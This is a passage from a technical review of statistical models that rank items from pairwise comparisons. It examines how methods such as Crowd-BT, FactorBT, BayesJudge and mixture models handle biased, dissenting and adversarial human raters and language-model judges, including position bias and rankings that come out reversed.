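How the model rates a dissenter also depends on how consistently they follow their own ranking. Suppose they are as noisy as the other raters and choose their own preferred item 80% of the time. They will then choose the consensus's preferred item with probability

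0.8 · (1 + τ)/2 + 0.2 · (1 − τ)/2 = 0.5 + 0.3τ

Setting this equal to 0.2 + 0.6η gives η = (1 + τ)/2, which is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree. If the dissenter always follows their own ranking, η is 0.5 + τ/1.2, limited to the range 0 to 1.

| τ with the consensus | Pairs ordered the same way | η, dissenter as noisy as others | η, perfectly consistent dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
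| 0.8 | 90% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.17 |

A dissenter whose ranking is unrelated to the consensus looks random. If τ is negative, the dissenter looks adversarial, and answering more consistently makes them look more so. The perfectly consistent dissenter in the last row gets a lower η than the noisy one. Crowd-BT then reverses the dissenter's answers and counts them in favour of the ranking the dissenter disagrees with.

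A rater with ordinary opinions can have a negative τ. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) models a rater's score for an item as a weighted sum of the item's features, with each rater having their own weights. If one rater cares only about an answer's accuracy and another only about its clarity, and the two features are unrelated across the items, the raters will agree on half the pairs. If the second rater instead weighs both features equally, they will agree on 75% (assuming that the features are normally distributed with equal variance). When two features trade off against each other, as thoroughness and brevity often do, a rater who cares only about one and a rater who cares only about the other will agree on less than half the pairs.

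Narimanzadeh and colleagues use the same model to describe a feature as a source of bias when researchers want it to have zero weight but raters give it some. Their example is a rater whose judgement of whether a comment is toxic depends on ethnic or racial features in the commenter's profile picture. Whether a rater is biased or dissenting therefore depends partly on which features the evaluator decides should count. Someone who prefers longer answers is biased if length is irrelevant to the task, but may be a legitimate dissenter if they value thoroughness. A one-number model treats both cases the same way.

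Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, measured how much honest disagreement distorts estimates of competence. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, who gave yes-or-no labels to 500 items. The groups had different true opinions on some items, and each rater also answered at random some of the time. Across many versions of the simulation, MACE's estimates of competence had an average correlation of 0.58 with the true values. NUTMEG, a model that takes each rater's group as input and allows the groups to have different answers, averaged 0.81.

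The correlations were about the same for members of the majority and the minority, so MACE misjudged both groups. One reason may be that each item had only five labels. Minority raters would by chance supply at least three of them on about 6% of items, which could make majority raters look wrong. Ivey and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely on such a model may mistake good raters who disagree for poor ones. The simulation used labels and known groups, so the numbers may differ for pairwise comparisons.

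At least one field study kept judges who disagreed with the consensus. In *Howzat?* (2024), judges compared hints for novice programmers written by people and by AI. The researchers measured how well each judge's choices fitted the shared ranking, but kept the inconsistent judges, reasoning that they may simply have different opinions. They also tested for a preference for one side and concluded that there was none, but the p-value was 0.06, close to the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak.

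### The adversary with one target

An adversary may want to promote one item, the target. If there are N items and all pairs are equally likely, the target appears in only 2/N of the comparisons. The table shows Crowd-BT's best fit for an adversary who always picks the target when it appears and otherwise judges like a careful rater. As before, the better item in every pair has an 80% chance of winning.

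| Number of items | Pairs that include the target | η if the target is the worst item | η if it is in the middle | η if it is second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 20 | 10% | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 100 | 2% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

Promoting a strong contender is hard to notice, unlike promoting a bad item on a short list. If the target ranks second out of 20, an adversary who always picks it is right against 18 of its 19 opponents. The adversary agrees with the ranking slightly more often than a careful rater, who would sometimes choose the lower-scored item in those pairs. The stakes are also highest here, because a small push could move the target into first place.

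An adversary can hide dishonest answers by also giving many honest ones. The adversary in the earlier example, who promoted one item in 8 of 40 comparisons, had an η of 0.73. If they judge another 160 pairs honestly, their η rises to 0.95, and all their answers gain weight, including the eight dishonest ones.

Suppose the target is slightly worse than the leader, and honest raters prefer it in 40% of their direct comparisons. If the adversaries' votes have full weight, the target ties the leader in these comparisons once adversaries make up one sixth of the raters. A reliability parameter that averages over all items gives almost no protection against this. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) instead assumes that adversaries can deviate arbitrarily from Dawid and Skene's model and may coordinate.

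A rater can favour certain items unintentionally. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025) simulated comparisons of 1,000 texts with true scores from 1 to 1,000, in which the annotator misperceived the scores of either 50 or 200 texts by 200 points. The 50 texts appear in about 10% of all possible pairs and the 200 texts in about 36%, but in many of those pairs a 200-point error would not change which text seems to score higher. Such an annotator could keep a high agreement rate while consistently misplacing particular items.

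Haak and Schaer measured the bias's effect on the ranking, not on reliability estimates. The bias distorted the ranking most when the true scores were normally distributed, presumably because most texts then have similar scores and a 200-point error moves a text past many others.

### Conditions, verdicts and damage

The table assumes the other raters are mostly careful, so they determine the consensus. "Cue" stands for length, position, brand or anything else that should not matter.

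| Rater | Condition | Verdict | Damage to the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows a cue | The cue usually points to the better item | Reliable | Items with the cue rise, and good items without it fall |
| Always follows a cue | The cue is right half the time, equally on close and lopsided pairs | Random | Almost none, but the answers are wasted |
| Always follows a cue | The cue usually points to the worse item | Adversarial | Reversing the answers favours items without the cue |
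| Follows a cue only on close pairs | The data include many lopsided pairs | Reliable | Similar items get extra noise, or the wrong order if the cue favours some of them |
| Dissenting | τ is near 0 | Random | The minority view disappears |
| Dissenting | τ is clearly negative | Adversarial | Reversed answers exaggerate support for the consensus |
| Reverses only close pairs | The data include many lopsided pairs | Reliable | Similar items move closer together or swap places |
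| Promotes one item | The item is in few pairs, or is already near the top | Reliable | The promoted item rises, while the order of the others hardly changes |

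## Can bias and honest disagreement be given their own terms in the model?

A single reliability number misclassifies biased raters because it measures only how often they agree with the consensus. Several richer models add a term for what raters respond to. If the evaluator has recorded a possible cue, such as screen position, a model can estimate how strongly each rater follows it. Without a recorded cue, the evaluator can still use a model to look for patterns in how raters disagree. Both approaches need more answers per rater, and a good fit doesn't show whether an unusual preference is a mistake.

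### A position term for each rater

The simplest addition is a number for how much a rater favours one side of the screen. Xu, Xiong and colleagues code a choice of the left item as 1 and a choice of the right item as −1, and model the answer of rater k as

answer = s_left − s_right + b_k + noise

where b_k is the rater's position bias. If the left item leads by 0.6, an unbiased rater's average answer is 0.6, which means picking that item 80% of the time. A rater with b_k = 0.2 picks it 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time when it is on the right.

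The model uses a straight line instead of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic curve. This makes it easy to fit, but it can predict impossible averages above 1 for lopsided pairs.

For a rater who always clicks left, b_k is close to 1 if items are placed on the left or right at random. Subtracting it from their answers leaves zero, so the model treats each answer as a tie. The rater then favours no item, although the false ties still pull the items' scores slightly closer together.

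Most raters presumably have no position bias, so Xu, Xiong and colleagues start with every b_k at zero and penalize any other value. As they relax the penalty, raters get a nonzero b_k one after another, usually starting with the most clearly biased. Knowing when to stop is hard, because chance alone will eventually make every rater look biased.

### Controlling the share of false accusations

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged raters who are in fact unbiased. To control it, Xu, Xiong and colleagues adapt the knockoff filter. They give each rater an artificial second position variable, the knockoff, which has the same correlations with the rest of the data as the real one but no effect on the answers. Then they relax the penalty and check which of the two enters the model first.

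A biased rater's real variable should usually come first, but for an unbiased rater either variable is equally likely to, since neither has any effect. The number of knockoffs that come first therefore estimates the number of unbiased raters whose real variable came first by chance. If 40 real variables and 4 knockoffs have come first by some point, about 4 of those 40 raters, or 10%, are probably unbiased. The method uses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this estimated percentage below a target.

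The method can be used without knowing in advance how many raters are biased, but it needs at least as many comparisons as twice the number of raters plus the number of items. Most datasets have that many.

Xu, Xiong and colleagues tested the method on 100 unbiased and 50 biased simulated raters, using all 120 pairs among 16 items. The unbiased raters made errors 10% to 40% of the time, and position swayed the biased raters in 10% to 40% of their answers. The target was for unbiased raters to make up no more than 10% of those flagged. The method found an average of 48.4 to 50 of the 50 biased raters, and 9.5% to 12.6% of the raters it flagged were unbiased, or roughly five to seven per run.

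The method's strict version guarantees the target, while its looser version guarantees only that the number of false accusations, divided by the number of flagged raters plus ten, averages at most 10%. The strict version adds one to the count of winning knockoffs, so with a 10% target it flags either nobody or at least ten raters. Xu, Xiong and colleagues flagged only six raters in the reading-difficulty data, so they must have used the looser version there. For a list of six, that version allows about 1.6 false accusations on average, or 27% of the list.

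The table shows what some of the flagged raters in three real datasets had clicked.

| Question | Raters | Flagged | Examples of left–right clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 94 | 17 | 63–0, 0–30, 191–9, 90–270, 32–48 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 6 | 5–0, 6–0, 19–3, 4–19, 22–8, 7–22 |
| Which university is more attractive? | 340 | 36 | 148–0, 1–0, 0–2, 253–324, 13–9 |

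Counts such as 148–0 leave little doubt that a rater favors one side. But the university list also includes a rater who gave only one answer, which is too few to reveal a bias, and one with a 13–9 split, when a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. The method allows about three or four false accusations in a list of 36, and raters like these may be among them.

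The rater with 253 left and 324 right clicks is probably biased, since a split this uneven would be rare by chance, but the bias is small (56% right). False discovery control limits how many flagged raters have no bias, but it doesn't show that the other flagged raters are biased enough to deserve a penalty.

In a fourth dataset, on image quality, 13 of the 20 raters flagged for one set of images had clicked left every time. Xu, Xiong and colleagues found that the website had preselected the left button. Removing that default would have worked better than any statistical model.

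The final step of the method, as described by Xu, Xiong and colleagues, keeps every answer and refits the scores with a position term for the flagged raters only. This contradicts the objection by Bugakova and colleagues that the method throws away all the answers of biased raters, including the good ones. On the age data, refitting brought the order of some people of similar age closer to the order of their true ages.

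### Several cues at once

FactorBT, the model of Bugakova and colleagues, can handle any list of recorded cues. Each rater k judges the items with probability w_k and otherwise responds only to the cues:

P(rater k chooses i) = w_k · p + (1 − w_k) · σ(r_k · x)

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability. The list x has one entry per cue, which is 1 if only item i has the cue, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 otherwise. The weights r_k describe how strongly the rater responds to each cue. If no cue distinguishes the items, the second part is a coin toss and the formula is the same as BBQ's.

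A position term in the Bradley-Terry model adds the bias to the gap between the scores, so the bias matters most when the gap is small. In FactorBT, a rater who is following a cue ignores the items, however different they are. The table compares the two models for a rater who favours the left, with settings that give position the same effect on close pairs in both.

| Pair (chance that the better item wins) | Better item's side | Added position term | FactorBT |
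|---|---|---|---|
| Close (60%) | Left | 86% | 83% |
| Close (60%) | Right | 27% | 25% |
| Lopsided (94%) | Left | 98% | 98% |
| Lopsided (94%) | Right | 80% | 39% |

The added term suits an "ugly" rater, who uses position to settle difficult cases, while FactorBT suits a rater who sometimes answers without comparing the items. An evaluator can tell which model fits better only from pairs where one item is clearly better and appears on the side the rater doesn't favour.

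Bugakova and colleagues first tested whether FactorBT recovers known parameters. In their simulation, 100 raters gave 4,000 answers in total about 100 items with two random cues. The correlation between estimated and true values was 0.92 for the scores, 0.81 for the parameter that determines w_k, and about 0.5 for the responses to each cue. So with 40 answers per rater, the model estimated whether a rater follows cues much better than which cues they follow.

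The same results include a ranking accuracy of 0.51, which would be no better than guessing. This is probably a mistake, since a correlation of 0.92 normally means about 87% of pairs are in the right order. The simulation was also easy, because the true scores were whole numbers from 0 to 99, so in 92% of pairs a rater who actually judged the items would be right more than 99% of the time.

On the reading-difficulty data, FactorBT was the most accurate method even before Bugakova and colleagues added raters who always chose the first passage. They take this as evidence that the original raters already had some position bias.

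In the first search-engine dataset, where Google should win, only FactorBT and the plain Bradley-Terry model kept it ahead for every number of added left-clickers. Crowd-BT did worse than plain Bradley-Terry, which treats all raters alike. Estimating reliability can make the ranking worse in this way when many raters share a preference, as users of Yandex's own platform may have done.

### When can a model separate bias from quality?

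A model can estimate the effect of a cue only if the cue varies separately from the quality of the items. With screen position, the evaluator can ensure this by showing pairs in both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, give a short proof that this works. Let d be the gap between two items for a given judge and b the judge's bias towards whichever comes first. The log-odds of choosing item i are

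d + b when i comes first, and d − b when i comes second.

The quality difference d is half the sum of the two log-odds, and the position bias b is half their difference. Suppose a judge picks item i 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so d is 0.49 and b is 0.90. Without the bias, the judge would prefer i 62% of the time. If i had always come first, the 80% could have resulted from a much better item and no bias, equal items and a strong bias, or anything in between.

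A Bradley-Terry model can sometimes estimate position bias even when each pair is shown in only one order, because the same items recur in different pairs. Suppose A is always to the left of B and C, B is always to the left of C, and being on the left adds b to an item's log-odds of winning. The log-odds for A over B and B over C then add up to the gap in strength between A and C plus 2b, while the log-odds for A over C equal the same gap plus b, so subtracting the second from the first gives b. This works only if the gaps add up exactly as the model assumes, so randomizing the sides is much safer.

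Cues that belong to the items themselves are harder. Nobody can show the same answer as both long and short without changing it. BARP (Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons), introduced by Ferrara and colleagues in 2024, deals with bias towards a group of items. As Shejole and colleagues describe it, the model is

P(rater k chooses i) = σ(s_i − s_j + b_k(g_i − g_j))

where g is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the others. The group could be essays by women, or chatbot answers from one company. If both items belong to the group, or neither does, the bias cancels, so only comparisons across the boundary reveal anything about it.

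Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, the answers determine only the *differences* between raters' biases. For example, if three raters have biases of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 towards the group, we can subtract 0.5 from each bias and add 0.5 to the score of every item in the group without changing any predictions. The biases become −0.3, 0 and 0.3, so the second rater looks neutral and the group looks better than it is. Choosing between the two versions requires an outside assumption, such as that the biases average zero or that a particular rater is neutral.

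The same applies to length if each item has a fixed length and the bias adds to the gap. A model can show that one rater likes long answers more than another does, but it can't show how much of the raters' shared preference for long answers is bias.

This may also help explain why Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT on the second search-engine dataset. Every comparison was between Yandex and Google, so the brand coincided exactly with what the evaluators wanted to measure. If FactorBT's cues included the look of the search engine, the model could attribute votes for Yandex to bias even though Yandex had the better results.

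Bias terms also take a fair amount of data to estimate. Suppose the scores are already known, the better item in each pair has an 80% chance of winning, and a rater has no position bias. Forty answers then give a 95% interval for b of about ±0.77. A bias of 0.69 would double the odds of choosing the left item, but forty answers are often too few to detect it. The interval is narrower for close pairs (±0.63 if the better item has a 60% chance of winning) and wider for lopsided ones (±1.30 at 94%). Reliability is easier to estimate from lopsided pairs, so measuring both bias and reliability requires a mixture of close and lopsided pairs.

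### A table of errors for each rater

BayesJudge describes a human rater by a table of error rates, as Dawid and Skene's method does. Each comparison has a hidden verdict of A, B or a tie, and each row of the table gives the probabilities of the rater's three answers for one verdict. The table below shows the two human raters in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues and a third rater they added later. The numbers are percentages for the answers A, tie and B.

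| Hidden verdict | Expert | Novice | Always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 5 / 5 | 50 / 25 / 25 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Tie | 10 / 80 / 10 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| B | 10 / 5 / 85 | 25 / 25 / 50 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

When all three rows are the same, each of the rater's answers is equally probable whatever the verdict, so the answers have no influence on it. The simulation had 1,000 comparisons, two language-model judges and the first two raters. When Zhang and colleagues added the third rater, the model estimated that rater's table correctly. The average uncertainty about the comparisons hardly changed (from 0.8176 to 0.8177), and the error in the expert's table fell slightly, from 0.065 to 0.048.

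Zhang and colleagues call the third rater adversarial, but this rater always answers A, regardless of the items. A and B were each the better item in 40% of comparisons, so this is a form of spamming, and Crowd-BT would also learn to ignore it. A stable average uncertainty is also weak evidence that the verdicts stayed the same. A harder test would add a rater who always picks the longer answer. If the longer answer is A as often as B, no row of the table would show this bias.

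Each table has six free numbers. A crowd rater who gave 20 answers would provide about seven answers per row, so the estimates would depend heavily on the prior, which assumes that raters are usually right. BayesJudge also treats every pair as a separate question. It produces a verdict for each comparison but no scores, so it can't use A's win over B and B's win over C to check an answer about A and C.

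For language-model judges, BayesJudge uses a position term and presents every comparison in both orders. In the simulation, removing this term lowered the log-likelihood of new data by 0.54 nats per comparison, compared with only 0.03 for removing the rater tables.

The model's estimates of position bias had the right direction but not always the right size. It estimated 0.01 for the unbiased judge, whose true bias was 0, and 1.40 for the biased judge, whose true bias was 2.0. When two answers were equally good, the biased judge's true odds of preferring the first were about 55 to 1, but the estimate implied only 16 to 1.

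Real judges differed widely in position bias. Zhang and colleagues had three language models compare news summaries from SummEval, a collection with human ratings, and all three favoured the summary shown second. For equally good summaries, the estimated odds of choosing the second were about 1.2 to 1 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 110 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The raw answers support the last figure, as Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second in both orders for 794 of 1,000 pairs, and the one shown first in both orders for only one.

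### Separating sensitivity from disagreement

None of these models can describe a rater who follows something that nobody recorded. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, let the model find such patterns for itself. In their model, the log-odds that judge k prefers i to j are

β_k(s_i − s_j) + u_k(v_i − v_j)

The first part is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which β_k is judge k's sensitivity to the consensus scores. The second part describes disagreement. Each item has a position v on a hidden scale, and u_k is how strongly judge k favours one end of it. The model can use several scales, but one is often enough.

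Without further rules, many combinations of these numbers would give the same predictions. Yu and colleagues therefore require the β's to average 1, the u's to average 0, and v to be uncorrelated with s. The consensus scores are then the average of all the judges' own scores, and v captures what is left over.

They illustrate this with three answers to a coding question, judged by one coding expert and two generalists. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete.

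| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's disagreement | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's own score | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's disagreement | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Each generalist's own score | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

All three judges have a sensitivity of 1, so a model with only a reliability parameter can't explain why the expert prefers A. The richer model shows the conflict, but its consensus still ranks the answer with the fatal bug first because two of the three judges prefer it.

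A flexible term like this could fit noise as if it were disagreement. Yu and colleagues checked for this by using cross-validation, which tests each version of the model on answers left out of the fit, to choose whether to include the term. In 50 simulations with no structured disagreement, cross-validation never selected the term. It selected the term in two of 50 runs when they flipped 10% of answers at random, and in every run with structured disagreement. These simulations had 3,000 comparisons, far more per judge than crowd raters usually provide.

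The next table shows how often each model predicted new answers correctly on four sets of chatbot comparisons. The judges were language models, with roughly 500 to 2,000 comparisons each.

| Dataset | Bradley-Terry | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| 45 recent chatbots | 61% | 61% | 62% |

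Sensitivity adds almost nothing here. A positive β makes the predicted preference stronger or weaker but never changes which item the model predicts a judge will prefer, so it can help only indirectly, by improving the consensus scores. The disagreement term can change the predicted winner, and on three datasets it adds six to eight points. This is good evidence that the judges have stable preferences of their own, but the test measures how well a model predicts the judges' answers, right or wrong, so it doesn't show that the consensus ranking is more accurate.

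The consensus can also be fragile. Yu and colleagues added one artificial judge who always favoured the bottom third of the chatbots and gave about as many answers as the whole panel. They then measured the correlation between the rankings before and after:

| Dataset | Bradley-Terry | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
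| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| 45 recent chatbots | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The disagreement term helps on the first three datasets, but a correlation of 0.17 or 0.23 means that the ranking still has little in common with the original. One reason is probably that the consensus is a plain average of the judges' scores, so a judge who always makes the same choice gets extreme scores and can shift the average a lot.

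GLM-4.5-Air, a real judge, caused a milder version of this problem. Its sensitivity and its disagreement with the other judges were both unusually high. Llama 4 Scout looked like pure noise on two datasets when GLM-4.5-Air was on the panel, but had moderate sensitivity once Yu and colleagues removed GLM-4.5-Air. A judge's sensitivity therefore depends partly on which other judges are on the panel.

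The model is also better suited to language-model judges than to crowds. Its main guarantees require each judge's comparisons to connect all the items, which takes at least n − 1 comparisons for n items. In the reading-difficulty data, each rater would need at least 490 comparisons, but the average is about 20. Yu and colleagues give a weaker condition for sparse data, but advise against relying on it because it is hard to verify. One disagreement scale would also add 1,111 parameters for that dataset's 12,728 answers, compared with only 26 parameters for ten judges and 20 chatbots.

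### Groups of raters with their own rankings

A mixture model instead assumes that each rater belongs to one of a few groups, each with its own set of scores. The EM algorithm can fit this model by alternating between calculating the probability that each rater belongs to each group and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each group, with every rater's answers weighted by that probability.

Crowd-BT is a simple relative of this idea because, as Shejole and colleagues point out, it mixes one ranking with its exact reverse. Crowd-BT mixes the two within each rater's answers, while a mixture of groups assigns each rater to one ranking. Random raters would belong to a group with equal scores for all items, and reversing raters to a group with reversed scores. Dissenters could have their own group, with its own ranking, so the model wouldn't have to treat them as random or adversarial.

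The number of comparisons needed to tell which group a rater belongs to depends on how much the groups' rankings differ. Suppose there are two groups with known rankings, and raters pick the item their group ranks higher 80% of the time. Only pairs that the groups order differently help to place a rater. If the rankings differ on 40% of pairs, as the dissenter's ranking in the first section does from the true order, it takes about 14 comparisons on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the correct group. If they differ on 10%, it takes about 55, which is more than many crowd raters provide. The algorithm also has to learn each group's ranking from that group's answers, so a small minority may not supply enough data.

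The task is easier when the groups are known in advance, as in NUTMEG, but only if the evaluator has recorded the characteristic that actually divides the raters.

Groups describe raters well when they fall into distinct camps, but a disagreement scale is better when they vary by degree. If each rater's scores are a weighted sum of two features, such as accuracy and clarity, the model of Yu and colleagues can represent everyone exactly with a single scale, whereas a mixture of groups would need many groups. Both a mixture and a single scale can represent two camps with completely unrelated rankings, since the scale can place the camps at opposite ends, so a good fit with two groups doesn't prove that two camps exist.

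### Error or legitimate view?

The richer models fit the data equally well whether a preference for long answers is treated as a bias or as a legitimate view, so the evaluator has to decide which it is.

The SummEval results show how much can depend on this choice. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same summaries, and Zhang and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons. They then predicted each rater's answers from the other evidence:

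| Evidence in the model | Accuracy on experts | Accuracy on crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| Both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

With human raters alone, the crowdworkers outnumber the experts and determine the consensus. Adding a single language model, GPT-4o-mini, reverses the outcome. Zhang and colleagues traced this to the error tables, where adding GPT-4o-mini had changed the model's estimates of which people were reliable. When they predicted from human answers only but used the tables from the joint fit, accuracy was 67.0% on experts and 43.3% on crowdworkers, close to the joint result.

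Zhang and colleagues regard this as a shift towards the experts' idea of quality. That is a reasonable interpretation, but it relies on knowing who the experts were, which was not part of the model's data. A language model whose preferences matched the crowdworkers' could presumably have strengthened the original consensus instead.

Even a simulation with known parameters may not have a single right ranking. Yu and colleagues simulated nine judges, six reliable only on mathematics and three only on coding, and hid the subject of each question from the models. Their richer model ranked chatbot A above chatbot B in 48 of 50 runs, the sensitivity-only model in 35, and the plain Bradley-Terry model in none. They counted ranking A first as correct because A had the higher average score across judges and subjects. But B won 51% of the direct comparisons, so B should rank first if the goal is to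 find which chatbot the panel would choose more often.

Some cues are easy to classify as bias, since nobody has a legitimate reason to prefer the answer on the left side of the screen. For others, such as length, an experiment can help. An evaluator could pad an answer with text that adds nothing and see whether the rater now prefers it. If so, the rater is responding to length itself, and a bias term is appropriate. If the rater rewards extra length only when it contains useful detail, the preference is better treated as a view about quality, and the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give it.

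## What happens when most raters are adversarial or share a bias?

Rater models measure each rater against a consensus that the raters produce. If most raters answer backwards, the fitted ranking can come out reversed. If most share a bias, the ranking will share it and the unbiased raters will look unreliable. A few comparisons with known answers are enough to correct a reversed ranking, but correcting a shared bias requires evidence chosen to expose that particular bias.

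### Two rankings that fit equally well

Take any solution that Crowd-BT has found, change the sign of every score and replace every η with 1 − η. Changing the signs turns each Bradley-Terry probability p into 1 − p, so the probability that the rater chooses item i becomes

(1 − η)(1 − p) + ηp

This is the original formula with its two terms swapped, so every answer, and therefore the whole dataset, is exactly as probable as before. The same is true of the Boltzmann-rational model, because β(s_i − s_j) stays the same when both β and the scores change sign.

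This second fit, the reversed solution, turns the ranking upside down and makes reliable raters appear to reverse their answers. More data can't rule it out, because each new answer is equally probable under both solutions.

The usual penalty terms don't distinguish a ranking from its mirror image either. Crowd-BT's virtual item has one win and one loss against every real item, so it penalizes both rankings equally. BoRaEM's Gaussian prior on β is centred on zero, so it gives β and −β the same density. Under such symmetric priors, the two solutions would cancel in an average over the whole posterior, and every item would have an average score of zero.

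A prior that favours honest raters makes one ranking more probable than its reverse. Suppose an evaluator thinks each rater independently has a 90% chance of being honest, and 60 of 100 raters support one ranking while 40 support its reverse. Each additional reversing rater makes a solution nine times less probable. The majority's ranking requires 20 fewer of them, so the prior favours it by 9^20, or about 10^19, to 1.

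That near-certainty comes entirely from assuming that raters are independent, which fails if one cause affects many of them at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that confusing instructions made everyone answer the opposite question. If the raters split 90 to 10, the probability that the majority's ranking is reversed is still 1%, however many comparisons they make.

### Why BBQ follows a reversing majority

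BBQ has no reversed solution of this kind because its quality parameter q can't be negative, so nothing can compensate for a change of sign in the scores. The model therefore has a single preferred direction, but it is the one that most of the consistent answers support.

Suppose 40 honest and 60 reversing raters each judge 40 pairs, honest raters pick the better item 80% of the time, and q has a flat prior. With the true ranking, BBQ fits the honest raters' answers and treats the reversing raters as random, whereas with the upside-down ranking it fits the reversing raters' answers and treats the honest raters as random. The upside-down ranking fits better by 154 nats, and a difference of just 4.6 nats means odds of 100 to 1. BBQ would therefore give the reversing raters a q near 1 and the honest raters a q near 0.

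In Crowd-BT, the true ranking would at least be one of two equally good solutions, whereas in BBQ it is only a lower peak of the likelihood. An algorithm that starts close enough to that peak can stay there, so gold questions could help BBQ too, but only by leading the algorithm to a fit with a much lower likelihood than the best one.

### Crowd-BT with a mostly unreliable crowd

Chen and colleagues tested how Crowd-BT performs as the crowd gets worse. They simulated 100 items with true scores from 1 to 100, picked 400 random pairs, and had ten of 100 raters judge each pair. They drew the raters' η values from Beta distributions with different averages. They started Crowd-BT either with every η set to 1, which treats all raters as fully reliable, or with each rater's η set to their accuracy on five gold questions.

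| Average η | Plain Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, all trusted at the start | Crowd-BT, started from gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.833 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.667 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.500 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.333 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.166 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

At an average of 0.333, three quarters of the raters are wrong more often than right. Crowd-BT puts only 10.9% of pairs in the right order if it starts by treating every rater as reliable, and 89.7% if it starts from the gold questions. These two figures add up to about 100%, as do the 12.2% and 87.8% in the last row, so the algorithm has evidently found the same ranking from both starting points but reversed it in one case.

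When most raters are bad, Crowd-BT is also less accurate than the plain model if its initial settings treat every rater as reliable. The rater model still reduces noise, but this brings the estimate closer to the wrong ranking.

The good result in the row for 0.500 probably involved some luck. When every η starts at 1, the first update of the scores is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, which put 54.2% of pairs in the right order. This crowd happened to lean slightly towards the truth, and Crowd-BT raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 84.9%. If the crowd had leaned slightly the other way, the share would presumably have been about 15%.

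The online version of Crowd-BT has the same weakness, and testing the raters more doesn't fix it. The next table shows its accuracy, averaged over the whole labelling budget, for different values of γ, the weight on learning about raters.

| Average η and prior on raters | γ = 0 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, optimistic prior, Beta(10, 1) | 25% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.333, prior from five gold questions each | 81% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
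| 0.500, prior from five gold questions each | 52% | 68% | 38% | 67% |

With the optimistic prior, the algorithm tests raters against its own reversed ranking, so honest raters fail. The last row suggests that when the crowd is evenly divided, it is hard to tell which direction of the ranking is correct, even with gold questions, since accuracy varies between 38% and 68% with no clear pattern.

Asking each of 100 raters five gold questions requires 500 extra answers. Far fewer are enough if the only question is whether the ranking is reversed. An evaluator can fit the model from any starting point and then check the ranking against a few pairs with known answers. If one direction gets 89.7% of pairs right and the other 10.3%, each randomly chosen gold pair changes the odds by a factor of 8.7. Three pairs that favor the same direction give odds of about 660 to 1 for it. The evaluator can answer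 these pairs instead of sending them to the crowd.

### BoRaEM's test of starting values

Shejole and colleagues varied the raters' starting value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on the face-age data. BoRaEM was equally accurate whether every rater started at β or at −β, which they attribute to the symmetry of the likelihood.

Under the update formulas, the symmetry should instead produce opposite rankings. Suppose one run starts with every β at 0.8, another with every β at −0.8, and both with all scores at zero. The equations for the first score update contain β² on one side and β on the other, so the second run produces the same scores as the first with opposite signs. In the next update of the β's, the numerator changes sign and the denominator doesn't, so the β's are opposite too. The same holds for every later update, so the two runs end with the same likelihood but opposite rankings.

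Shejole and colleagues report the same pattern for Crowd-BT, which performs equally well at η and 1 − η, and the same objection applies. Their description of BoRaEM includes no step that corrects an upside-down ranking. The program may contain one, such as reversing all the signs when the average β is negative. That would be a sensible default, but it relies on the assumption that most raters are honest.

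BoRaEM's normal starting value of 0.8 makes the same assumption less visibly. Shejole and colleagues call it a "neutral reliability assumption", but although it treats all raters alike, it favors one of the two directions, because the first score update then gives everyone equal weight and usually follows the majority.

### Ruling out adversarial raters

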